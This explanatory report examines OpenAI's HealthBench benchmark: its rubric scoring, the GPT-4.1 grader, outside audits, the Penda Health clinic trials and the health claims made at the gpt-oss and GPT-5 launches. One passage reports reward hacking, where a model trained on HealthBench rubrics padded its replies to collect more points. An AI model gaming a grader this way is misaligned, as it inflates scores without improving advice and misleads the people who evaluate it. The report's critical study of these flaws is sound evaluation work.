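# Karan Singhal and the health performance claims in OpenAI's 2025 model launches

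## Karan Singhal's team and how HealthBench scores an answer

Karan Singhal leads health AI at OpenAI. In May 2025 his team released HealthBench, a test of how well language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) answer questions about health. OpenAI later cited HealthBench scores when it described what its 2025 models could do in medicine, most prominently at the launch of GPT-5 that August. A HealthBench percentage works quite differently from an exam mark, so readers need to know what it measures to judge those claims.

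Singhal came to OpenAI from Google, where he co-proposed and led the project behind Med-PaLM, a language model adapted to medicine, according to Google Research's profile *Karan Singhal*. The Org's directory entry *Karan Singhal* dates the move to April 2024. In early 2026, on *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he said his team had set out to make medical expertise more widely available, give OpenAI's safety research a demanding practical setting, and bring society along with a high-stakes technology through partnerships and work with policymakers.

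In a May 2025 LinkedIn post, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Singhal said HealthBench was meant to give AI researchers shared standards to aim at and healthcare organisations evidence about what the models can and cannot do. Ethan Goh, who directs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, pointed out that the older tests mostly used multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams, and that models were already scoring close to 100% on them.

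### The conversations and their criteria

OpenAI built HealthBench with 262 physicians who have practised in 60 countries. The test contains 5,000 simulated conversations with members of the public or health professionals, across 26 specialties and 49 languages. OpenAI produced them by having language models write dialogue and through adversarial testing, in which people try to draw bad answers out of a model. *Medmarks* (2026), a larger suite of medical tests that includes HealthBench, reports that language models generated most of the conversations, a filter removed those that were irrelevant, unrealistic or inconsistent, and physicians then wrote marking criteria for each one that remained.

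Those criteria form the rubric, the weighted list used to mark one reply. HealthBench has 48,562 distinct criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), which used HealthBench questions to audit Google's AI search summaries, gives two examples. A reply earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. About 30% of the criteria in the paper's sample carried negative points.

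Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. The counts below come from Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for a version of the test in a UK government software library.

| Theme | Conversations | What a good reply does |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | 1,097 | Fits the advice to local diseases and resources |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,071 | Hedges where symptoms or evidence are unclear |
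| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | Matches the user's level of knowledge |
| Context seeking | 594 | Notices missing information and asks for it |
| Emergency referrals | 482 | Recognises an emergency and directs the user to care |
| Health data tasks | 477 | Handles clinical notes and records |
| Response depth | 360 | Gives as much detail as the user needs |

Each criterion also has a label for the quality it checks, which OpenAI calls an axis. Completeness accounts for 39% of criteria, accuracy for 33%, context awareness for 16%, communication quality for 8% and instruction following for 4%. The larger share for completeness than for accuracy matters when scoring long replies.

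OpenAI also published two smaller versions. HealthBench Consensus covers 3,671 of the conversations and uses only 34 criteria, for behaviours such as referring emergencies. Singhal explained on the podcast that a criterion counts in this version only where a majority of several physicians agreed that it applied to the conversation. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations on which models from several companies had done worst and which still seemed to be of high quality. Low scores on HealthBench Hard are therefore partly a result of how OpenAI chose the conversations. Some of those models' poor results were also due to chance, so a newer model may score a little higher than they did for that reason alone.

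### From a reply to a score

The scoring runs as follows.

1. The model under test reads the conversation and writes one reply.
2. A second language model, the model grader, reads the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. OpenAI uses its own GPT-4.1 for this. The grader repeats the step separately for every criterion in the rubric.
3. The scoring code adds up the points of all the criteria that the reply met, including the negative ones.
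4. It divides that sum by the total of the positive points, which is the most the reply could have earned.
5. It averages the results over all conversations.

In an invented example, a parent writes that a two-year-old has a fever and a stiff neck. The rubric gives 10 points for telling the parent to seek emergency care at once, 7 for asking about a rash or unusual drowsiness, and 5 for explaining why the two symptoms together are worrying. It deducts 8 for naming a dose of medicine without asking the child's weight. A reply that sends the family to hospital at once, explains why, and names a dose without asking the child's weight earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 of a possible 22 points, or 32%.

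That reply got the most important thing right and still scored 32%, so a HealthBench score is not a count of correct answers. The scoring can also make a reply look better than it is. If the reply had also asked about the rash, it would have scored 14 out of 22, or 64%, with the careless dose still in it. Points earned for good content offset points deducted for bad content, and readers can't tell from the final percentage whether a model lost marks through omissions or dangerous advice.

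Penalties can push a single score below zero. A reply to the same parent that met only the fourth criterion would score −8 out of 22, or −36%. Averaged with the first reply's 32%, that gives about −2%. According to Inspect Evals, the code keeps negative scores for single conversations but limits the final average to between 0 and 1, so this pair would appear as 0.0%. OpenAI reports the same figure for the older GPT-4o on HealthBench Hard in a chart released with its gpt-oss models. GPT-4o's replies did earn points there, but penalties cancelled and perhaps outweighed them. Because the reported score leaves out any amount below zero, a gain measured from it could be smaller than the real one.

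An average score doesn't show how good or bad individual replies are. OpenAI has a second measure to address this, which Singhal called worst-of-N. The model answers the same conversation N times, and only the lowest score counts.

These scores all measure written replies. HealthBench does not test how patients understand or act on them, and it leaves out images and speech, a gap Singhal acknowledged. He told The Cognitive Revolution that if the overall score rises for a model that people are using, health will improve, and that his team could defend this statement. HealthBench alone cannot support that claim because it does not measure health outcomes. Singhal also cited a study with the Kenyan clinic group Penda Health in which, he said, diagnosis and treatment improved significantly when clinicians had an AI assistant. In that study, though, trained clinicians used the model, so patients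 did not rely on it directly.

OpenAI also wrote the test, supplies the grader and reports the results. Singhal said that the advisers closest to his team turn the views of its physician network, about 260 people, into both tests and training data. OpenAI's models therefore learn from doctors whose preferences the test also rewards, an advantage that competitors lack. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained its models on HealthBench conversations.

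### How far to trust the grader

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader by comparing its judgements with 60,896 from 186 physicians, each stating whether one reply met one criterion. The measure, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to identifying met and unmet criteria. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a reanalysis of the data. Physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would score about 0.44. Agreement between the grader and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement among the physicians.

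Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on a random sample of 3,000 graded examples and found scores of 0.707 for GPT-4.1 and 0.681 for physicians compared with one another. Singhal said on the podcast that the grader did a better job than the average physician. The figures support this if "better" means closer to other physicians' decisions.

Physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases that Borgohain and Mariathas examined. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and the criterion being judged explained 15.8%. The remaining 82% was specific to the individual case, and neither medical specialty nor the wording of the criteria accounted for much of it. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in a conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Because most of the disagreement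 is case-specific, it should largely average out over 5,000 conversations, so a model's average score can be stable even where single verdicts are unreliable.

Averaging would not remove a consistent bias in the grader, and there is less evidence about this kind of error. All 60,896 judgements in OpenAI's check concern the 34 consensus criteria. The full test relies mainly on criteria each written for a single conversation, and the check does not show how well GPT-4.1 grades those.

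Changing the grader can also change scores substantially. Inspect Evals uses the smaller GPT-4o mini by default, and with that grader OpenAI's o3 scored 50.5%, compared with the 60% OpenAI had published. On HealthBench Hard, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from a published 2% to 20.5%. Each rerun covered only 250 conversations, so sampling may explain some of the differences. Even so, HealthBench scores from different graders should not be compared directly.

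### What outside audits found

The most damaging audit, *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, University of Oxford, 2026), tested whether a good answer's rubric score falls when a medical error is added. The researchers had another model insert a single mistake into each of o3's replies to 500 HealthBench questions, leaving the rest of the reply unchanged. The mistakes came from 13 types, such as a wrong dose, a missed contraindication or false reassurance about an urgent symptom. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 pairs of original and altered replies, and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error would change diagnosis or management.

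Most often, the original and the corrupted reply got the same score. Counting each tie as half, the original scored higher 59.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It scored higher in a majority of pairs for only three of the 13 error types. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics detected least often, although the clinicians agreed unanimously that some of these errors mattered.

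A physician who writes a rubric in advance can list the facts a reply should contain and a few mistakes to expect, but cannot list every wrong number a model might produce. Two other graders, from Google and the Chinese company Z.ai, also returned ties more often than any other result, which suggests that the rubrics, more than GPT-4.1, explain the ties. Every reply in that regrading came from o3, so it cannot show whether GPT-4.1 favours OpenAI's models over their rivals. Farrow and colleagues planted their errors, and real models may make different ones. They also did not verify that the original replies were free of mistakes. Still, the finding means that a high score can establish that a reply contained much of what physicians asked for, but cannot rule out a serious error that nobody had thought to list.

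Other critics object to basing the criteria on physicians' opinions. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, argue that these opinions can bring regional habits and personal quirks into the test, with the worst effects in poorer countries, where local guidelines may differ and tropical diseases get little coverage. They would tie each criterion to a published clinical guideline and weight it by the strength of the evidence. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival test built from guidelines, adds that HealthBench does not clearly explain why one criterion outweighs another.

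These arguments are about the test's design, and the nearest thing to a measurement weakens them somewhat. *Position* (2026) compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's 2026 successor to HealthBench, with authoritative guidelines. Of 985 clinical criteria, 881 (about 89%) had support in a guideline, and only 28 contradicted one. An AI system did most of the matching, with manual checks, and the result may not carry over to the original HealthBench. Still, the finding suggests that physicians writing criteria for OpenAI mostly ask for what guidelines recommend.

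OpenAI has acted on one criticism of HealthBench, that it favors longer replies. Most criteria reward a reply for including something, so a longer reply has more chances to earn points. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model's replies grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters when it was trained on HealthBench rubrics. HealthBench Professional now corrects for length. According to *MDIA* (2026), it lowers the score by 0.0000294 for each character beyond 2,000, or about 2.9 percentage points per thousand characters.

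The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by the medical model's developers, applied the same procedure to HealthBench Hard with a steeper rate of about 7.8 percentage points per thousand characters. KMed-31B was ahead of GPT-5.6-sol and Claude-Opus-5 before the correction. Afterwards it scored 25%, behind GPT-5.6-sol at 41% and Claude-Opus-5 at 32%. Its replies averaged about 4,100 characters, compared with about 1,700 for GPT-5.6-sol.

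Some of that extra length is useful. *MDIA* reports that in its tests on HealthBench Professional, replies under 2,000 characters did worst because they left out details that earn points under the rubric. No single rate of deduction can separate padding from needed detail, but the length correction still matters because it can reverse a ranking. OpenAI introduced it only after the 2025 launches.

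## April to 5 August 2025: the health results for o3, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 and o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in April 2025. It published health scores for both about four weeks later, when it released HealthBench on 12 May.

### The scores OpenAI published in May

o3 led with 60%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 52%. GPT-4o, in its August 2024 version, reached 32%. TechRound reported that Gemini's accuracy was solid but that it lost marks for incomplete replies, so the eight-point gap may not mean that it made more medical mistakes than o3.

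OpenAI put the improvement on HealthBench from GPT-4o to o3 at 28%, which is the difference in percentage points between their scores of 32% and 60%. In July, OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), which lists Singhal among its 18 authors, reported that performance had doubled between the same two models. "Doubled" rounds up a relative rise of 87% between the same scores. Readers could easily take the two statements for separate results, and neither means that o3 made half as many errors.

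OpenAI also pointed out that GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest of the GPT-4.1 models, scored higher than GPT-4o and was about 25 times cheaper to run, which could help clinics with little money. But GPT-4o's score was low, at 32%.

TechRound reported that the worst-of-N score, based on the worst of 16 replies to each conversation, could be a third below the average, or about 40% for a model averaging 60%. A patient normally asks once and cannot know whether the reply is typical or the worst of 16. OpenAI said its newer models had improved on this measure too, and acknowledged that there was more to do.

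### The comparison with physicians

In May, OpenAI compared models with doctors and announced that the models "already outperform experts in writing responses to examples tested in our benchmark" (quoted in HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems*, 2025).

OpenAI asked physicians to write replies to HealthBench conversations, some without AI, some with drafts from September 2024 models, and some with drafts from o3 and GPT-4.1. Replies written without AI scored lowest. Physicians given the older drafts improved on them, but those given drafts from o3 and GPT-4.1 did not, on average, write replies that scored higher than the drafts. This is why OpenAI said that doctors no longer improved on its newest models.

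The drafts may simply have been very good, or the physicians may have improved them in ways the rubrics could not measure. If a doctor corrects a wrong dose in one of o3's replies, that could matter more to the patient than everything else in the text, but it earns no points unless the rubric has a criterion about that dose. When Farrow and colleagues later planted single errors in o3's replies, the score most often stayed the same, and removing an error would presumably leave it unchanged just as often. The older drafts probably left out more, and a physician who adds missing content does earn points. GPT-4.1's result has a further problem, because GPT-4.1 was also the grader and so marked its own replies.

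OpenAI itself noted that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. The comparison leaves out most of what they do with a patient, including physical examination and follow-up. It supports the narrow claim that, under the same conditions, o3 and GPT-4.1 write replies that include more of what physicians put in a rubric than physicians' own replies do.

The specialists whom Fierce Healthcare quoted that week mostly praised the test and did not discuss the claim about doctors. Ethan Goh said that many companies were already using language models in healthcare but were "frankly not doing a great job" of evaluating them, because they were rushing to get a working prototype out. He thought HealthBench "somewhat" filled that gap. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, liked the physician-written criteria and the breakdown of errors by theme. He considered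 HealthBench complementary to MedHELM, Stanford's own set of tests, because HealthBench covers situations outside health systems. Justin Norden, who runs the health AI company Qualified Health, welcomed the open release because others could verify the results. He thought the technology was already good enough to change healthcare and that the main barrier was adoption. Singhal and his co-authors would make the same argument in July.

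### The gpt-oss models

On 5 August OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that anyone can download and run. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) includes a section on health, and a chart that OpenAI published with it gives these scores, with both gpt-oss models at high reasoning effort:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Consensus |
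|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 59.8 | 31.6 | 92.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 57.6 | 30.0 | 90.0 |
| o4-mini | 50.1 | 17.5 | 91.8 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | 10.8 | 82.6 |
| o1 | 41.8 | 7.9 | 91.5 |
| o3-mini | 37.8 | 4.0 | 91.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.0 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

OpenAI wrote that gpt-oss-120b "nearly matches" o3 on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard. The scores support this, with gaps of 2.2 and 1.6 points. OpenAI also said the model outperforms GPT-4o, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini "by significant margins". That is true on the same two tests but not on HealthBench Consensus, where gpt-oss-120b scored below o1, o3-mini and o4-mini and beat GPT-4o by just over a point. OpenAI published the Consensus scores without discussing them.

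The shortfall is small for gpt-oss-120b but not for gpt-oss-20b. OpenAI said the smaller model performed slightly better than o1, which was true on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard. But on Consensus it fell 17.4 points short of a perfect score, about twice o1's shortfall of 8.5. It also scored six points below GPT-4o, which it beat by more than ten points on the full test. Consensus covers behaviours such as referring emergencies, so a clinic choosing a model has good reason to look at this column first.

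Higher reasoning effort did not improve the models' Consensus scores. Going from low to high effort raised gpt-oss-120b from 53.0 to 57.6 on HealthBench and from 22.8 to 30.0 on HealthBench Hard, but its Consensus score fell from 90.6 to 89.9. The smaller model's Consensus score fell from 84.9 to 82.6.

OpenAI argued that open models could be especially valuable in global health, where money is short and privacy can be a constraint. A clinic that runs a model on its own computer doesn't have to pay for each query or send patient records to an outside company. However, gpt-oss-120b needs a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas gpt-oss-20b can run on a machine with 16. The poorest clinics could therefore afford gpt-oss-20b most easily, but it has the weak Consensus score.

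The gpt-oss models also do worse in some languages. OpenAI tested them on general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b averaged 75.7% but scored 60.7% in Swahili and 50.1% in Yoruba, while gpt-oss-120b averaged 81.3% but scored 72.3% in Swahili and 62.4% in Yoruba. These questions were not specifically medical, but the models are probably weaker on medical questions in those languages too.

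The health section ends with a disclaimer that OpenAI did not intend the models to diagnose or treat disease, or to replace a doctor or other clinician. The company has little power to hold users to this because, as it acknowledged elsewhere in the card, it cannot revoke access to an open model after release.

### From test scores to clinics in Nairobi

HealthBench scores come from simulated conversations, and Singhal has argued for more realistic evidence. In a talk for the American Medical Informatics Association on levels of clinical evaluation, he presented four kinds of test: multiple-choice questions, human ratings of open-ended answers, human evaluation of real tasks away from the clinic, and studies within clinicians' actual work. HealthBench is closest to the human ratings of open-ended answers, except that a model grades the answers.

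In July 2025 Singhal and his co-authors wrote in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) that the main bottleneck in health AI was now the "model-implementation gap", the distance between a model's abilities and its use in practice, rather than the need for better models. Singhal is the last of the paper's 18 authors, seven of whom worked at OpenAI. The company paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

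The study took place at Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Penda had built a tool called AI Consult that sends the clinician's notes, without patient identifiers, to an OpenAI model at key points in a visit. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the clinician may open, or red for a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge a red response before going on, but still makes every decision.

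Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. In the end, 57 clinicians had it and 49 did not. The published total is 39,849 visits, but the paper's counts for the two groups (20,589 and 18,990) add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

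In the main period, from 1 March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). Korom and colleagues report one fewer diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 13.9. That works out to a drop of about 5.5 percentage points for diagnostic errors, from roughly 35% of visits to 29%, and about 7.2 points for treatment errors, from roughly 57% to 49%. The reviewers still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where the clinician had the tool.

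These results came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 32% on HealthBench. o3 was not yet available when the study began, and Penda considered speed more important than the extra ability of a reasoning model. OpenAI's best clinical evidence in the summer of 2025 therefore came from a model near the bottom of its HealthBench chart. The results show that a model with a low HealthBench score can be useful as a second check on a trained clinician, but they cannot show that o3, which scored higher, would have prevented more errors.

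The tool's effect depended heavily on how Penda introduced it. During the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, a change that could have been due to chance, and clinicians often ignored red alerts. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote it, and told each clinician how their response to alerts compared with their peers'. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert dropped to 20% in the AI group and stayed around 40% in the comparison group. This supports Singhal's emphasis on implementation, but the 16% and 13% figures therefore reflect both AI Consult and coaching that the comparison group did not get.

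The reviewers also saw only the written record, so some of the apparent improvement may be better note-taking. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, with a median of about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 for those without it. Pairs of reviewers agreed only modestly on whether a visit contained an error. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

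Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1, the model that grades HealthBench, rate the visits. It found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, while physicians found 12.7%. Korom and colleagues suggested that clinicians in the AI group may have learned to write notes that a language model would rate well, because one had already been checking their notes. GPT-4.1 agreed with individual physicians more often than physicians agreed with one another, but still gave a larger estimate of the benefit, so good agreement on single cases evidently doesn't rule out bias in the overall result.

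Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could easily explain. Only about 39% of patients answered. Staff filed seven safety reports in the AI group and five in the other, with one death in each group. Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm.

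Park (2025) covered the study for Time in *AI Helps Prevent Medical Errors in Real-World Clinics*. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School told the magazine, "This is what I was waiting for." Goh wanted other places to replicate the findings. Singhal said he had been surprised that clinicians used AI Consult to learn. There is some evidence that they did, as the share of AI-group visits that triggered a red alert at the first check fell from 45% to 35%.

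Penda was already taking part in a randomised trial designed to measure patients' health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) followed 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics, where AI Consult now used a later version of GPT-4o. Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and 94 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, although the unadjusted number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

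The trial rules out a large benefit over two weeks, but not a small one. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Expert reviewers again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans to be better with AI Consult. This time clinicians had no extra incentives to use it, and many did not follow its advice. The experts rated 92% of a sample of 1,000 red-alert responses as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only about 20% of them.

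## 7 August 2025: the health claims at the GPT-5 launch

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, two days after the gpt-oss models. It became the default in ChatGPT for free and paying users, replacing GPT-4o, o3 and three other models. In its launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), OpenAI named health, writing and coding as ChatGPT's three most common uses and said it had improved performance in all three.

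Singhal's name appears in the post only in the alphabetical list of contributors, and he did not present on the launch livestream. The day's health claims therefore came from OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Singhal later described how testing had helped his team. In *OpenAI’s Karan Singhal on How He’s Driving ChatGPT Health Advancements* (2026), he said that once you know how to evaluate a model's health answers, "it becomes a lot easier to improve it". That is a good reason to build a test, but scores on a test that guides a company's work may rise faster than the quality of its models' advice.

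### "Best model yet" and the disclaimers

In the post, OpenAI called GPT-5 its "best model yet for health-related questions" and wrote that it scored significantly higher on HealthBench than any previous model. It said GPT-5 would also point out possible concerns, ask questions, and fit its answers to the user's situation, knowledge and location. The company warned that ChatGPT "does not replace a medical professional" and suggested using it to understand results, prepare questions for a doctor and weigh options.

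OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, has a stricter disclaimer: the models "are not intended for the diagnosis or treatment of disease".

"Best yet" and "not a replacement" are compatible, because a model can beat all its predecessors and still be unsafe to rely on without a doctor. The line between weighing options and treatment is harder to draw, and the patient story OpenAI chose for the livestream was an unclear case.

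### The livestream

Altman opened by comparing GPT-5 to a PhD-level expert in any subject, according to Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, a machine transcript of the event. He said the model could help people understand their healthcare and make decisions about it. Max Schwarzer, who leads OpenAI's post-training team, called GPT-5 the company's most reliable model for health so far.

Altman returned later for a segment on health alone. He said that people used ChatGPT for everyday care advice and "sometimes even a life-saving diagnosis", and called GPT-5 "the best model ever for health". He also described HealthBench as an evaluation "on real world tasks". HLTH's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5 with Healthcare Focus as Altman Champions Medical Applications* (2025) quotes nearly identical words, so the wording is not a transcription error. OpenAI's post used a more careful phrase, "realistic scenarios".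 HealthBench conversations are simulated and no patient acts on the replies, whereas Altman's phrase, taken literally, meant that OpenAI had tested GPT-5 on actual medical work.

He then introduced Felipe Millon, an OpenAI employee, and his wife Carolina. In October 2024, when she was 39, doctors diagnosed her with three cancers in one week, including an aggressive breast cancer. She received the first biopsy report by email and understood only the words "invasive carcinoma", so she gave ChatGPT a screenshot, and it explained the report in plain language. When she spoke to her doctor three hours later, she already had a basic idea of what she was facing.

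Her doctors later disagreed about whether she should have radiotherapy and left the decision to her. She said ChatGPT's account matched what they had told her, covered more than a 30-minute consultation could, and helped her compare the risks and benefits.

All of this happened with earlier models. The couple tried GPT-5 by asking it their original biopsy questions again. Felipe said it also told them which results were still pending and what to ask the doctor. Their story shows convincingly how a patient can use ChatGPT to prepare for a consultation. But it is one case, told by an employee's family at a product launch, and cannot show how often ChatGPT misreads a biopsy report.

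The radiotherapy decision fits the post's advice to use ChatGPT for weighing options. But both that decision and Altman's remark about life-saving diagnoses are hard to reconcile with the card, where OpenAI said the models were not intended for treatment. Nobody repeated either disclaimer during the health segment. Fierce Healthcare pointed out in *OpenAI's Sam Altman touts benefit of GPT-5 for healthcare* that more consumers could start relying on GPT-5 for help with treatment decisions because it was on the free plan.

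Near the end, Olivier Godement, who leads OpenAI's platform business, relayed endorsements from two companies. He said scientists at the drug company Amgen, an early tester, had found GPT-5 particularly good at reasoning about complex data, such as scientific literature or clinical data. He also said Oscar, a New York health insurer, had found it the best model for clinical reasoning, and gave the example of "mapping complex medical policy to patient conditions". That is an insurer's task and quite different from diagnosing a patient. He gave no figures for either company. HealthBench does not test drug design or insurance policy, so these endorsements do little to support its scores.

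Altman went further at a press briefing, where he called GPT-5 the best model in the world in several categories, including healthcare knowledge (Albergotti, 2025, *OpenAI debuts GPT-5, calling it ‘major upgrade’ from previous models*, Semafor). The next day he described a possible product rather than GPT-5 itself, telling Fox Business that a company could use the model to build a physician assistant, which would "potentially save a lot of lives" (*OpenAI's Sam Altman says GPT-5 could 'save a lot of lives'*).

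### The scores of the two GPT-5 models

GPT-5 in ChatGPT was a system of several models. The fast one, gpt-5-main, succeeded GPT-4o, and the slower gpt-5-thinking, which reasons before it answers, succeeded o3. A router chose between them according to the type and difficulty of the conversation, the tools it needed, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this". OpenAI published these HealthBench scores in a chart with the system card:

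| Test | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 67.2 | 54.3 | 59.8 | 32.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 46.2 | 25.5 | 31.6 | 0.0 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.7 | 94.3 | 92.8 | 88.7 |

OpenAI gave only one of these numbers in the text of its launch post, the 46.2% on HealthBench Hard. On that test gpt-5-thinking beat o3 by 14.6 percentage points, about twice its 7.4-point lead on the full test. The 1,000 hard conversations are part of the full 5,000, so the table's scores imply rough scores for the other 4,000. These are about 72.5% for gpt-5-thinking, from (5 × 67.2 − 46.2) ÷ 4, and about 66.9% for o3, an improvement of between five and six points.

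The full-test gain is a better guide than the Hard score to how much gpt-5-thinking improved, because OpenAI had chosen the Hard conversations because earlier models scored low on them. There was still a reasonable case for putting the Hard score first, since difficult conversations leave more room for improvement.

The claim that GPT-5 scored higher than any previous model is true of gpt-5-thinking but not of gpt-5-main, which scored 5.5 points below o3 on HealthBench and 6.1 points below it on HealthBench Hard. On both tests, gpt-5-main also scored below gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model OpenAI had released two days earlier. On HealthBench Consensus, gpt-5-main scored higher than both o3 and gpt-oss-120b.

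OpenAI said the fast model "answers most questions", but neither the post nor the card's health section gives the share of health questions that went to gpt-5-thinking. Paying users could select that model. Free users had to rely on the router or ask for more thought in the prompt, and OpenAI warned that full reasoning might take a few days to reach them. Once free users hit their usage limit, a smaller model took over. One such model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, did well, scoring 64.1% on HealthBench, 40.3% on HealthBench Hard and 96.5% on HealthBench Consensus. The card's health charts do not include gpt-5-main-mini, the small version of the fast model.

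The effect of the launch therefore depended on which model a person had used before. Someone who had always used GPT-4o moved to a system in which even the fast model scored 22 points higher on HealthBench, but someone who had taken medical questions to o3 could now get an answer from a lower-scoring model. OpenAI has since narrowed the gap between its fast and slow models. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant, released to free users in May 2026, performed about as well as the company's latest frontier models across a set of health tests.

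The gpt-5-thinking scores also come from runs at high reasoning effort, which OpenAI described in the post as "the upper bound of what a user might experience". The card's health charts don't show the model's scores at lower settings. gpt-oss-120b had scored about seven points lower on HealthBench Hard at low effort than at high effort, so the difference for gpt-5-thinking could be considerable.

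OpenAI wrote that its GPT-4o results came from the version in ChatGPT in August 2025, but the 32.0% on HealthBench matches the figure it had published in May for the August 2024 version. OpenAI may have reused the old result. If so, the table doesn't show exactly how much ChatGPT improved on launch day.

The card's health comparison includes only OpenAI models, so it cannot support Altman's claim that GPT-5 was the best in the world or the post's description of 46.2% as a new state of the art. Both claims may still have been true. In May, OpenAI had published HealthBench scores for Grok 3 and Gemini 2.5 that were far below gpt-5-thinking's but about level with gpt-5-main's. But by August xAI had released Grok 4, and the card has no score for it.

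### The three error rates

A HealthBench score doesn't separate omissions from mistakes, so OpenAI also reported how often models made three kinds of error. It measured these rates on examples from HealthBench Consensus.

- Hallucinations on hard conversations are false statements in replies to conversations that belong to both HealthBench Hard and HealthBench Consensus.
- Urgent errors are failures to tell the user what they need to know when the stakes are high and the situation may be ambiguous.
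- Global health errors are failures to allow for local diseases, standard treatments or access to care when the context is unclear.

Each rate is an average of several narrower results from the original HealthBench work. OpenAI gave these percentages, where lower is better:

| Error | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-main | o3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations on hard conversations | 1.6 | 3.6 | 12.9 | 15.8 |
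| Urgent errors | 0.4 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 20.6 |
| Global health errors | 0.0 | 5.3 | 6.2 | 13.7 |

OpenAI's arithmetic is correct. It said hallucinations fell eightfold from o3 to gpt-5-thinking, and 12.9 ÷ 1.6 is 8.1. It said urgent errors fell more than eightfold from o3 and more than fiftyfold from GPT-4o, and the published figures give 8.5 and 51.5. The largest ratio is somewhat uncertain because of rounding. If the rate reported as 0.4% were actually 0.44%, the reduction from GPT-4o would be about 47-fold.

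The fiftyfold figure compares OpenAI's old fast model with its new slow one. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI said it was most helpful to compare each model with its predecessor, and gpt-5-main's predecessor is GPT-4o. Urgent errors fell about elevenfold between those two, from 20.6% to 1.8%. That is still a very large improvement in the model most people were using. Most of the fiftyfold drop also came before GPT-5, since o3's rate was already down to 3.4%.

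The fast model made fewer errors than o3 on all three measures, even though it scored lower on HealthBench and HealthBench Hard. One likely reason is that the full test gives much of its credit for completeness, so a reply that leaves out useful detail loses points even if it contains no hallucination and misses no emergency. Avoiding those errors may well be worth more to a patient than the extra detail. But OpenAI overstated the result when it wrote that gpt-5-main did better than all previous models "across all evaluations". That is true of the error rates but not of HealthBench or HealthBench Hard, which are in the same section of the card.

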